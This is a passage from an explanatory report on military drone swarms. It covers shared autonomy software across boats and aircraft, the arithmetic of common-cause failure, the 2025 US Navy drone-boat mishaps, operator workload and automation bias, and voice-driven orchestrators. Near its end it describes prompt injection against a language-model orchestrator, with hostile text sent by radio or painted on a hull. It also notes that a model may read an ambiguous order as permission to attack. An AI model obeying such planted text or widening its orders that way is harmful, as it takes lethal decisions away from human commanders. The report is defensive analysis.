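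The extra information was correct and no vehicle had a fault. But a new link changes the eigenvalues of the network, and a formation is stable only if the controller can cope with all of them. Physically, a link can create a loop that carries a correction round the group and returns it late enough to add to the error. This result comes from a calculation rather than a flight. The single vehicle would have passed a stability test, as would the whole formation without the extra link, so neither test would have revealed the problem.

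## Shared software across boats and aircraft, and why vehicles fail together

The boats in the previous section could divide up a strait because they all ran compatible software. Armed forces want the same compatibility between vehicles from different makers, and between boats and aircraft. They hope to pay for software once, train operators once and drop a disappointing supplier without scrapping its vehicles. But shared software also lets one mistake stop many vehicles at the same time, which appears to have happened to a group of US Navy drone boats in May 2025.

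### Interfaces, code, models and networks

"Common software" can mean that vehicles share interfaces, source code, trained models, or a control system and its network. A fleet can share any one of these without the others, and each spreads a different kind of fault.

An interface is an agreed format for messages between two pieces of software. It specifies what each message contains, which units it uses and how often it arrives. A mission program might send "go to this position at 12 knots", and the vehicle's own software might reply with its position, fuel and engine state. Developers can write either program without knowing how the other works. The US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines such an interface between an aircraft and its mission autonomy, and ExecutiveGov reports that the service publishes the standards openly so that companies can build to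 them. The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) does a similar job for uncrewed surface and underwater vessels. It divides a vessel's software into services, such as manoeuvring, sensing and engineering, and defines the messages between them.

Two vessels that comply with UMAA share any mistake in the standard, even if they have no code in common. Suppose an interface did not specify whether headings refer to true or magnetic north. Two careful companies could make different choices, and each program would pass its own tests. Where the two norths differ by 10 degrees, boats that followed the same order for ten nautical miles would end up about 1.7 nautical miles apart.

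Shield AI sells its Hivemind software, which the Pentagon chose for the LUCAS attack drone, as one product for many vehicles. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* lists work with a large jet drone, a target aircraft and a Lakota helicopter. HavocAI, a Rhode Island company founded in 2024, began with boats and has since bought an aerial drone company to combine the two. Its chief executive, Paul Lwin, said in April 2026 that its hundred or so boats had shown they can work together (Fitzpatrick, 2026). That is a company claim, and it is unclear whether all of them did so at once. HavocAI and the contractor Leidos planned a smaller but more demanding trial for the autumn, with about ten vehicles at scattered locations, to show that craft on the sea, under it and in the air can cooperate.

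A trained model is a neural network that has learned from examples, such as a recogniser that picks out warships in camera images. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake on the same picture. A boat and an aircraft could need separately trained models even if they run identical recognition code, because their cameras see ships differently. A camera two metres above the water sees ships from the side and has a horizon about 5 kilometres away, while a camera 300 metres up sees their decks from above and has a horizon about 60 kilometres away. Michael Bastin of Northrop Grumman told Inside Unmanned Systems that future vendors will deliver model updates automatically, "already validated for safety", for instant use across many military systems. If that happens, any error the validation missed will reach all of those systems.

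The control system and its network connect the vehicles to each other and to their operators. Anduril's Lattice gathers and displays sensor data, sends out tasks, and can also run on the vehicles. At a 2026 exercise called Lanternfish, Lattice passed sonar tracks to operators through the Navy's own control system, according to an Anduril press release in Seapower, *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). L3Harris, a large defence contractor, has a more ambitious product called AMORPHOUS. In Munoz's *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*, a company executive describes it as coordinating thousands of vehicles in several domains through one digital backbone, though this was a goal for software still in development. Vehicles with nothing else in common can fail together if such a backbone goes down or distributes a bad command, and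 an attacker who captures one vehicle may be able to exploit the same links.

### What the Air Force has shown

In February 2026 the Air Force announced that A-GRA worked on both prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software ran on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind went onto Anduril's YFQ-44A. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported that the Air Force concluded it can separate mission software from particular vehicle hardware.

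Flight testing was at an earlier stage than the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* suggests. It reports that both software vendors had started semi-autonomous flight tests, but Anduril said at the time that it looked forward to flying the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's software "very soon", according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). Shield AI has since told Inside Unmanned Systems that it flew the aircraft and carried out a mission from start to finish, including mid-mission changes.

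During the Collins flight, which lasted more than four hours, a person on the ground sent commands and the aircraft followed them. The flight was a good test of whether the interface relays commands correctly, but a weaker test of software that must choose its own tasks.

The Air Force announced two of the four possible pairings of program and aircraft. Each program ran on only one of the prototypes, so the result doesn't show that either can move to the other aircraft. Shield AI's work on other airframes is better evidence of portability, but the company has published little about how much code it had to change each time. In October 2026 the Air Force also controlled a YFQ-44A in flight from a crewed F-22 fighter, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). The fighter is one more system that must use the same message definitions as the drone.

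### The case for sharing

The most common argument for shared software is cost. Ryan Bunge of Collins told Inside Unmanned Systems that A-GRA lets a company invest in a single autonomy core and use it on several vehicles instead of starting again for each programme. A common interface does reduce the work. The U.S. Air Force has a pool of six companies that can supply mission autonomy. If each of them wanted to run its software on both prototype aircraft without a common interface, engineers would have to write 12 adapters. With a common interface, each company and each aircraft maker would need only one, for a total of eight. A third aircraft would raise the totals to 18 without the interface and nine with it.

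But the number of pairings doesn't fall. Six programs and two aircraft still make 12 combinations, and any of them may behave badly in a way that the others don't. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says users can swap autonomy software between platforms in "hours rather than months". That may well be long enough to install a program and check that messages get through, but it isn't long enough to find out how the new combination behaves in bad weather, with a failed sensor or beside another aircraft. The section on safety cases discusses how much of the old test evidence still counts after a swap. If most of it has to be collected again, sharing software will save a good deal of programming but much less testing.

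The training argument is strongest in Ukraine. Alex Fink, an executive at Swarmer, says that more than 500 drone manufacturers operate there, and no unit could learn hundreds of separate control systems. A common display lets an operator order a search the same way whichever company built the drone, but it doesn't make the drones behave alike. If the display uses the same "hold" button for every vehicle, the operator still has to know which ones will stay in place.

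Shared code also gets repairs out faster. A company can correct a fault once and send the new version to the whole fleet, whereas a fleet running five unrelated programs may have the same weakness in several of them without anybody noticing. Fink says that software can now be updated in mid-flight. This is useful when an enemy changes its jamming every month, but a bad update can reach just as many vehicles as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, before most of their owners knew it had arrived. Fast repair is therefore an advantage only if somebody can test the update first, or try it on a few vehicles before the rest receive it.

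The final issue is the freedom to change supplier. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's acquisition of these aircraft, said that the A-GRA results prove "that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", according to Air Force Times. The contracts partly support him. The U.S. Air Force pays the full licence fee only if a vendor delivers a useful combat capability, requires continuous compliance with A-GRA and can give licences to any of the six companies over six years. But the threat to switch is credible only if a rival's software has already flown on the same aircraft. Otherwise the Air Force would face months of tests before it could replace a supplier it was unhappy with.

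This freedom comes from sharing interfaces, and sharing code can take it away. If every aircraft ran Hivemind, the Air Force would depend on Shield AI more than it ever did on the maker of one aircraft. A shared control network can create the same dependence. Defense Daily's *Anduril Pitches Lattice For Port Defense, Demonstrates Sea Integration At BlueTide* (2026) reports that Anduril showed a 30-foot boat from another company, Voltaic Marine, working within Lattice at the 2026 event. A navy that connects its fleet through Lattice can change boats easily, but replacing Lattice would affect every boat.

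Skydio, an American drone maker, disagrees that hardware and software are better developed separately. A spokesperson told Inside Unmanned Systems that the company designs perception, planning and control together to optimise them as one system. Skydio has an obvious interest in saying so, but the engineering point is sound, because a general interface can carry only the information its designers expected every vehicle to have. If one aircraft can detect ice on its wings but the standard has no message for ice, the mission software will keep sending it into cloud.

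### What "stop" means to a boat and to an aircraft

Suppose a mixed group loses its link to the operator and the mission software orders every vehicle to hold. A boat can put its engine in neutral, but a two-knot current will then carry it two nautical miles in an hour, which is inconvenient in open water and dangerous in a shipping lane. A quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs low. Some underwater vehicles float up when they stop, and there may be a ship above them.

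A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at all, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. It has to circle. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 60 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 640 metres. The aircraft therefore needs a clear circle of sky almost 1.3 kilometres across, at a height that no other member of the group is using, and it can stay there only as long as it has fuel.

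Good layering solves part of the problem, because the mission layer can send the same "hold" message to every vehicle and leave each vehicle layer to carry it out. But the mission layer's plans also depend on how much fuel holding uses. A planner written for boats may give waiting no penalty, since a drifting boat uses hardly any fuel. If engineers reuse it for aircraft without adding a penalty, it could keep three aircraft circling while it works out the best division of tasks, then assign them sectors they no longer have the fuel to reach.

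Numbers in the code can be as specific to a vehicle as its shape. A rule to keep 80 metres from any obstacle gives a boat moving at 5 metres per second 16 seconds to react, but an aircraft moving at 60 metres per second only 1.3 seconds. In 1996, reused software destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket because it contained a hidden assumption about speed that was true of the rocket's predecessor but not of Ariane 5.

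Test results from one vehicle may not fully apply to a similar one. Anduril has been testing vehicle autonomy, mission autonomy and payloads every day on a surrogate vessel while it builds its first autonomous ship, according to Seapower. The company can learn a lot from those tests about how the mission software chooses routes and tasks, but less about steering, because a ship with a different length, weight and engine will turn and stop differently.

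The software that deals with tasks and messages in general terms does transfer between boats and aircraft. The auction rules of the previous section work for both, provided that each vehicle calculates its bids from its own speed, fuel and sensors. Maps, message handling and much of the operator's display can also be shared. This is a large amount of code, so sharing it brings real savings, but those savings are mostly outside the layer that prevents collisions.

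### The arithmetic of failing together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several units at once from one shared fault. In February 2007, several F-22 fighters lost their navigation and other systems as they crossed the International Date Line, and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The fault was in the software they all carried, and they failed together because they crossed the line together. In a chain reaction, by contrast, one failure causes the next, as when a boat stalls and another runs into it.

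Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1970s. A plant with three backup pumps looks extremely safe if one multiplies together the odds of each pump failing, but a single flood or maintenance mistake can disable all three. The beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming introduced, deals with this through one number. β is the fraction of each unit's failure risk that comes from causes it shares with the other units. If a unit fails with probability p, the model splits p into two parts:

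shared risk = βp  
separate risk = (1 − β)p

A shared failure takes out every unit, while separate failures strike each unit independently.

Take 30 boats, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing during a mission. On average, 1.5 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k boats fail is

C(30, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k boats from 30. Adding this up from ten boats to thirty gives about 1.2 in a million. A commander who needed 21 boats and sent 30 could stop worrying about breakdowns.

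If a tenth of the risk is shared, so that β is 0.1, the shared risk is a tenth of 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, and the whole fleet fails about once in 200 missions. Losing ten or more boats becomes over 4,000 times as likely, although no boat is less reliable than before.

| Share of the risk in common (β) | Missions in which no boat fails | Missions in which all 30 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | practically never |
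| 1% | 22% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 25% | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 46% | 1 in 40 |
| All of it | 95% | 1 in 20 |

The average loss is about 1.5 boats in every row. Sharing software changes only how the losses are spread, including by making perfect missions more frequent. That makes the danger hard to see in exercises. With β at 0.1, a navy has a 90 per cent chance of completing 20 missions without a total failure. It would need about 600 missions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

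The usual remedies for unreliable equipment do little about shared faults. Sixty boats with the same shared fault fail together as often as thirty. Better engines and hulls reduce only the risk of boats failing separately. If engineers halved that risk, from 4.5 to 2.25 per cent, the fleet would lose fewer boats on an ordinary mission but would still lose all of them on one mission in 200.

The figure of a tenth is an assumption for this example. Engineers estimate β from failure records or checklists, and for duplicated hardware they often get between 1 and 10 per cent. Software can be much worse, because identical programs that receive identical inputs will normally fail identically. Boats spread over a strait receive different inputs, so some of them keep going. The beta-factor model ignores such differences because it assumes that either one boat fails alone or all thirty fail together.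 More elaborate models allow a shared fault to affect only some of the units, but they need more data, and drone fleets have produced very little. "Failure" also covers everything from a boat that sinks to one that drifts until a crew restarts it.

### Three mishaps off California in 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a possible hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure in November 2025, in an article quoted by Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy told the Journal that it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of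 "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected and checked the software configuration at once.

Accounts differ on how many boats stopped. The Journal's figure of 30 is the number planned for launch. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the Journal, reports that over a dozen idled. Anduril said in its reply that several had to be towed back to shore, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. All three could be correct if fewer than half the boats idled. Independent failures are not a plausible explanation. If each boat had a 5 per cent chance of failing by itself, the odds of losing 13 or more out of 30 would be about one in 1.5 billion. Even with a 20 per cent chance each, they would be roughly one in 300.

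Anduril also disputes the meaning of the event. According to Chomsky, the company acknowledged a software fault and said it had fixed it before testing resumed. TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), a weak source, paraphrases the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, as saying that an autonomous boat correctly stopped after a faulty command. The two descriptions are compatible if one part of the system produced a bad command and another part did not carry it out. Luckey would then be right that each boat did what its designers intended. But stopping is safe for one boat because other vessels can steer round it and a crew can fetch it. It is less safe when a dozen or more boats are adrift at night, and their designers seem to have considered the safety of each boat separately.

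The public evidence on the May failure therefore points to software or its configuration, and no account attributes the failure to an operator. The evidence doesn't establish whether the fault was in Lattice or in its connection to the boats.

The mishap of 23 June is better documented and involved all three kinds of error. The fullest description is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) excerpts. A support boat was towing a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies, out of Channel Islands Harbor. GARCs running L3Harris's software and others running Anduril's were due to take part in the test. Crews were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea, but it came on during the tow on one of the L3Harris boats.

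The software had a rule to keep 80 metres from every other object, which is sensible in open water, but this boat was tied to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone then turned and came back towards the towboat at speed. Nobody has explained why, and the 80-metre rule doesn't account for it. The captain of another towboat put his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out of the water. The episode lasted three minutes, and he escaped serious injury.

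According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that removed the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. The design was also weak, because a single remote message could remove the lock while people were alongside. Unlocking the mode is different from switching it on, and Manson writes only that it had "somehow" come on. A problem with integrating the boat's software may explain this. David Jeans of Reuters quotes an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed both this mishap and a later one on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software added from outside.

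The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said the vehicle had received an inadvertent command that turned on the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, and it would not confirm that the boat was a GARC. L3Harris told Manson that the operator didn't work for the company and that L3Harris software had controlled vehicles from several manufacturers. The first point shifts the blame for the command but doesn't explain why the software acted on it as it did.

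During a July demonstration of the Pentagon's leading drone boats, a BlackSea boat and one from its rival Saronic collided. According to Jeans, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, the other ran into its starboard side. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat hitting a wave, riding over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) says that BlackSea's boat struck Saronic's, but it relies on Jeans's reporting, which doesn't say which hit which. A fuller copy of the Reuters text in Taiwan News identifies one of the boats in the video as GARC-096, but that doesn't settle the question either.

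According to this account, a software failure caused the stall, but the public record doesn't show why the second boat failed to avoid a stationary one. Its sensors may have missed the obstacle, its software may have misjudged the distance, or it may have relied on position reports that had stopped coming. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The collision was a chain reaction between two makers' boats, so it is poor evidence about failures with a common cause. It does suggest that buying from different companies creates its own dangers if their boats can't signal to one another that they have stopped.

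Anduril's general defence is that reporters picked out a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests and relied on its competitors for the stories. It says more than 200 engineers run these tests at six sites, and that it improves by failing often. A low failure rate over thousands of tests would suggest that p, the chance that one vehicle fails, is low, but it can't be used to estimate β unless many vehicles ran together in those tests. Anduril's better point is that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to discover such problems.

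### What the Navy and the companies changed

After the June accident, the Navy's training activity held a safety stand-down and began adding new procedures, according to DefenseScoop. Engineers also added a physical button to the boats that blocks accidental commands to start the autonomy, and made each boat prominently display its current mode. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons, according to Isegoria's excerpt.

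The button is a good remedy because it doesn't depend on the software that failed, so a message sent by mistake can no longer start the boat by itself. The display helps people nearby, who previously had to guess the boat's mode from its behaviour. Neither change would have prevented the May failure, in which the boats stopped when they should have moved. The only known remedy for that failure is Anduril's correction to its software, and the company has not published what it corrected.

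The July collision led the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought the technology for the tests, to indefinitely pause an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million, two people told Jeans. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product. Nobody has said publicly that L3Harris software was running on either boat in the collision. By August 2025, the Navy office that bought the drone boats was also under review because of a series of setbacks. The Navy had dismissed the office's admiral earlier in the year after an inspector general substantiated a complaint against him.

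### Whether different software would help

One way to reduce common-cause failure is to buy programs from two companies and give each to half the fleet. Suppose each program runs 15 of the 30 boats and has a 1-in-200 chance per mission of stopping all 15, and the two fail independently. The whole fleet then stops only about once in 40,000 missions, but because either program can fail, the fleet loses half its boats about once in 100 missions.

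Splitting the fleet helps if the mission can continue with half the boats. If ten boats are enough to watch the strait, the split fleet is about 200 times less likely to fail. If the task needs all 20, losing either half ruins it, and the chance of failure doubles. Armed forces say they want swarms for missions that can continue with half the group.

The weak point is the assumption that the two programs fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested it. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

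Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many, and on some inputs as many as eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the hypothesis of independence. Later analysis found that separate programmers had made the same logical errors, and that different errors had also caused failures on the same inputs, because some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

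Supporters of diverse software objected that the programmers were students and that the experiment lacked the strict procedures a serious project would use to keep designs apart. Professionals might well do better. But after the experiment, anyone who wants to multiply the two programs' failure probabilities together has to show that the programs fail independently. Diversity still helps, because two programs that sometimes fail together are safer than two identical ones, which almost always fail together.

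If only a tenth of the inputs that stop one company's boats also stop the other's, the whole fleet fails once in 2,000 missions instead of once in 40,000. That is ten times less often than with a single program, but twenty times more often than if the failures were independent.

Two companies that supply the Air Force under A-GRA have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. They write to the same interface, which makes it practical to buy different programs, and their aircraft may use the same satellite navigation and maps. If both train recognisers on the same government images, both may miss the same disguised launcher. The buyer also has to pay for two programs, two sets of tests and operators who know the quirks of both. The July collision is a reminder that the programs also need to be tested alongside each other.

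Cheaper forms of diversity may give some of the benefit. Operators could install an update on a few boats first and on the rest some weeks later, so that a bad update can't stop all of them. Designers could also vary what boats do when they reject a command, so that some idle while others hold their position or head slowly for a safe area. But staggered updates leave part of the fleet with the old fault for longer, and if an update changes the messages between boats, those with it and those without it may not be able to work together until the whole fleet is updated.

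## How one operator supervises many vehicles

In the Ukrainian trench attacks, the operator chooses the zone and orders the attack, and the software chooses which bomber drops its load and when. Whether the operator controls such an attack depends on which decisions people leave to the software. The same is true for one person in charge of thirty boats, who also has far less time for each.

### What the person decides

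A person can authorise a group's actions in small or large units:

| The person decides | Example order | The software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Each movement | "Turn left, now descend" | How to keep the vehicle stable |
| Each engagement | "Strike the launcher in this picture" | Which vehicle strikes, by what route and when |
| A class of targets | "Attack any tank in this valley before noon" | Which objects are tanks, and in what order to attack them |
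| A mission with limits of area and time | "Keep enemy forces off this beach until noon" | What to attack, if anything, to achieve the aim |

The limits on time and area matter as much as the description of the target. If an operator has just watched a short stretch of road, permission to attack any tank there in the next five minutes covers few situations the operator hasn't foreseen. The same permission for a whole district overnight covers more of them, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering.

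Armed forces often describe a human as "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. These phrases work fairly well for a single missile, but for a group they don't specify how many strikes each approval covers. A person who approves 20 strikes with one button press is in the loop, and so is a person who examines 20 pictures and approves each strike separately. A person on the loop also has little control without enough time to object. If the software presents 20 targets and attacks after a minute unless the operator objects, an operator who needs 30 seconds per target can examine only two, and the drones attack the other 18 unexamined.

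The Swarm Forge demonstration of January 2026 also left it unclear whether the operator or the software chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that a leader drone would identify what to hit and three followers would attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). Both descriptions could be true if the operator marked three particular tanks and the leader then found them again, or if the operator approved tanks as a class.

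### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at a given standard of performance. Researchers at Brigham Young University developed the usual estimate in the early 2000s:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a vehicle can work alone for 120 seconds before its performance drops too far, and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one operator can supervise 120 ÷ 10 + 1 = 13 vehicles, a number called the fan-out. The operator spends 10 seconds on the first vehicle, then has 120 seconds to attend to 12 others before the first needs attention again.

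The calculation assumes that the operator never rests and knows at once what each vehicle has been doing. If it takes 5 seconds to find out, each intervention lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 9. Better autonomy raises the fan-out. To supervise 100 vehicles at 10 seconds each, the operator would have to be able to leave each one alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes.

The number of vehicles matters much less if one order can go to all of them. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface from OFFSET, the DARPA programme on swarms for fighting in cities. The operator used touchscreen gestures to show how the rovers should be distributed over an area, and software on each rover worked out where it should go. The same gesture works for five rovers or fifty. But Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability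 on Operator Workload* that operators often still need to look at single robots, for example to diagnose a fault. They add that the number of robots one operator can supervise varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal limit would not be useful.

The formula also assumes that vehicles need help one after another. If they find 20 candidate targets at once and each takes 30 seconds to assess, the operator needs ten minutes to assess them all. In that time, a truck moving at 30 kilometres per hour travels five kilometres. Requests can also be delayed without such a burst. If they arrive at random and each takes 30 seconds to handle, the average wait is 15 seconds when the operator is busy half the time and two and a quarter minutes when the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time.

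There are only a few ways to handle a queue of 20 targets. The vehicles can wait, which uses fuel and may let targets escape. More operators can share the work, which reduces the saving in staff. The operator can spend 3 seconds on each target instead of 30, or approve them as a class. Either of these clears the queue within a minute, but the operator then decides much less about each target.

### One commander and a hundred robots

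The best evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET's final field exercise, at a US Army urban training site. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their team's "swarm commander", who was in charge of about a hundred aircraft and ground robots. In an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams explained how the trials worked.

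The commander used a virtual reality display and started with a prepared mission plan. To change or add to the plan, the commander picked a predefined "play", adjusted it to the situation and sent it to many vehicles at once. Adams compares this to a quarterback adjusting a play in American football. The vehicles handled routine problems themselves. Missions lasted about three hours but a drone's battery lasted only about 20 minutes, so a drone running low requested a replacement and flew home. With a hundred drones in the air, one would need replacing every 12 seconds on average, which is too often for any commander to arrange by hand.

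Adams asked the commander every ten minutes to rate their workload and their stress or fatigue. In the final exercise, which gave her about ten days of data, the commander also wore physiological sensors. An algorithm used the sensor readings to estimate five components of workload and combined the estimates into one figure.

The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. According to Adams, these overload periods usually lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful times, such as a day with winds of 29 miles per hour. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, from Mobility Engineering Technology, reports that in one mission segment the longest overload period lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, and 95 per cent of the estimates were in the normal range. Workload rose while the commander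 prepared a play and fell once it was sent. Launching the prepared plan made no real difference to workload.

This is a strong result for a field trial, but a narrow one. The researchers could not control the weather or keep the number of vehicles constant, so the study can't show how workload grows with the size of the swarm. The commanders were trained on a system their own team had built. The sensors measured how hard a commander was working, not how often the commander made mistakes. A commander could complete a mission and still misjudge a target. If overload comes at the most stressful moments, it may also come just when the commander has to make decisions about targets. 3 minutes and 35 seconds is long enough for seven such decisions at 30 seconds each.

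"One person" also refers only to the person giving the orders. Adams recalled colleagues charging batteries, setting out vehicles, pulling robots off the field when it rained and rewriting code on the spot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of an OFFSET team's five large field experiments, lists a commander, a swarm operator, a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and support staff. The commander planned the mission and did not directly command the swarm. An army that hopes to need fewer people by using swarms should therefore count everyone involved, as the Ukrainian officer did when he counted three people for three drones.

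### Steering a swarm and trusting it

More recent laboratory experiments isolate parts of the operator's job. Hunt and colleagues tested what happens when a swarm changes size, as it would if an enemy shot some of it down. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The swarms in the first experiment had 4 to 20 drones and changed by at most two drones between clips. Viewers tended to find a clip harder if the previous swarm had been slightly larger than if it had been the same size. Losing a drone or two may therefore do little to reduce the operator's workload.

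In a second experiment with larger changes, this effect faded. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy fell, and several viewers described sudden increases as stressful. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding vehicles gradually where possible. The evidence is modest because the viewers were volunteers recruited online who only had to watch. The researchers acknowledge that in practice, software can do most of the watching, and operators will spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

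In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants tried to herd 25 simulated boids into a pen, either by teleoperation or through a helper robot that worked like a sheepdog. They penned about 20 with the helper and 10 by teleoperation. The result did not clearly depend on how tightly the flock stayed together. It supports giving operators a higher-level way to influence a group, but sheepdog methods work best when everyone agrees where the group should go.

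The main danger in deciding whether to accept the software's suggestions is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with a usually reliable computer aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events.

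In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This is a problem for a system meant to be usable by any servicemember without special training, because a short course may leave users in the group most likely to trust it too readily.

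Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI system's advice made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also take time to read. If each one adds 15 seconds, the operator with 20 targets needs 15 minutes instead of ten. In another 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people think first, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw the advice. The participants liked these designs least. None of these experiments involved a swarm, but a swarm's interface could easily copy the design that worked by showing the operator the picture of a vehicle before the label "launcher".

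*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), which reviews the ethics of human-swarm teams for a Dutch research project, stresses that software has already filtered, scored and ranked what appears on the operator's screen. If the software ranks 20 candidates and the operator has time for five, the ranking determines which 15 go unexamined. The project is also working on adaptive autonomy, in which the software takes over tasks when it detects that the operator is overloaded. This could keep the operator's workload in the normal range, but the software would then make the most decisions when the situation was most confusing.

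### From a spoken order to a vehicle's command

The Pentagon wants to make supervision easier by letting people give orders in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with awards of up to $100 million. In the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the warfare group, asked for technology that lets commanders state the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want without clicking through menus. He also wanted the human to still clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

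Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those that failed one round could not enter the next. Early work involved only software, with live vehicles to follow. Later rounds added sharing information about targets and finally covered everything from "launch to termination", according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson in the Los Angeles Times.

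AI Spectrum India, a weak source, lists a universal command format, "playbooks" of actions for each platform and logs for later review among the requirements. An orchestrator of this kind would handle a spoken order in four steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a command with fixed fields, such as which vehicles, what action, where and until when.
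3. The orchestrator picks a stored action that each type of vehicle can perform.
4. Task allocation divides the work, and each vehicle's own software carries out its part.

One of the Pentagon's sample orders is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east". Engine noise could change "fifteen" to "fifty" in a similar spoken order before it reaches the language model. The model also has to interpret the order. "All" could mean every pod on the map or only this operator's, and the pods could each move five kilometres and keep their formation, or gather on a line five kilometres to the east. A human crew would probably know from the situation what the operator meant, or ask.

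Another sample order is harder. It tells vehicles to hold and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", but it doesn't define a threat or say whether the vehicles should report, follow or attack one that crosses. In *Team Players*, an article on language interfaces for naval robots, Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with their own assumptions. If the model assumes "attack", it turns an order to wait into permission to engage a class of targets that no person has chosen.

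An enemy could also cause a misreading on purpose through prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it as an instruction. The text could be sent in a radio message or painted on a hull, if the orchestrator passes it to the model along with the operator's order.

### Checks and read-backs

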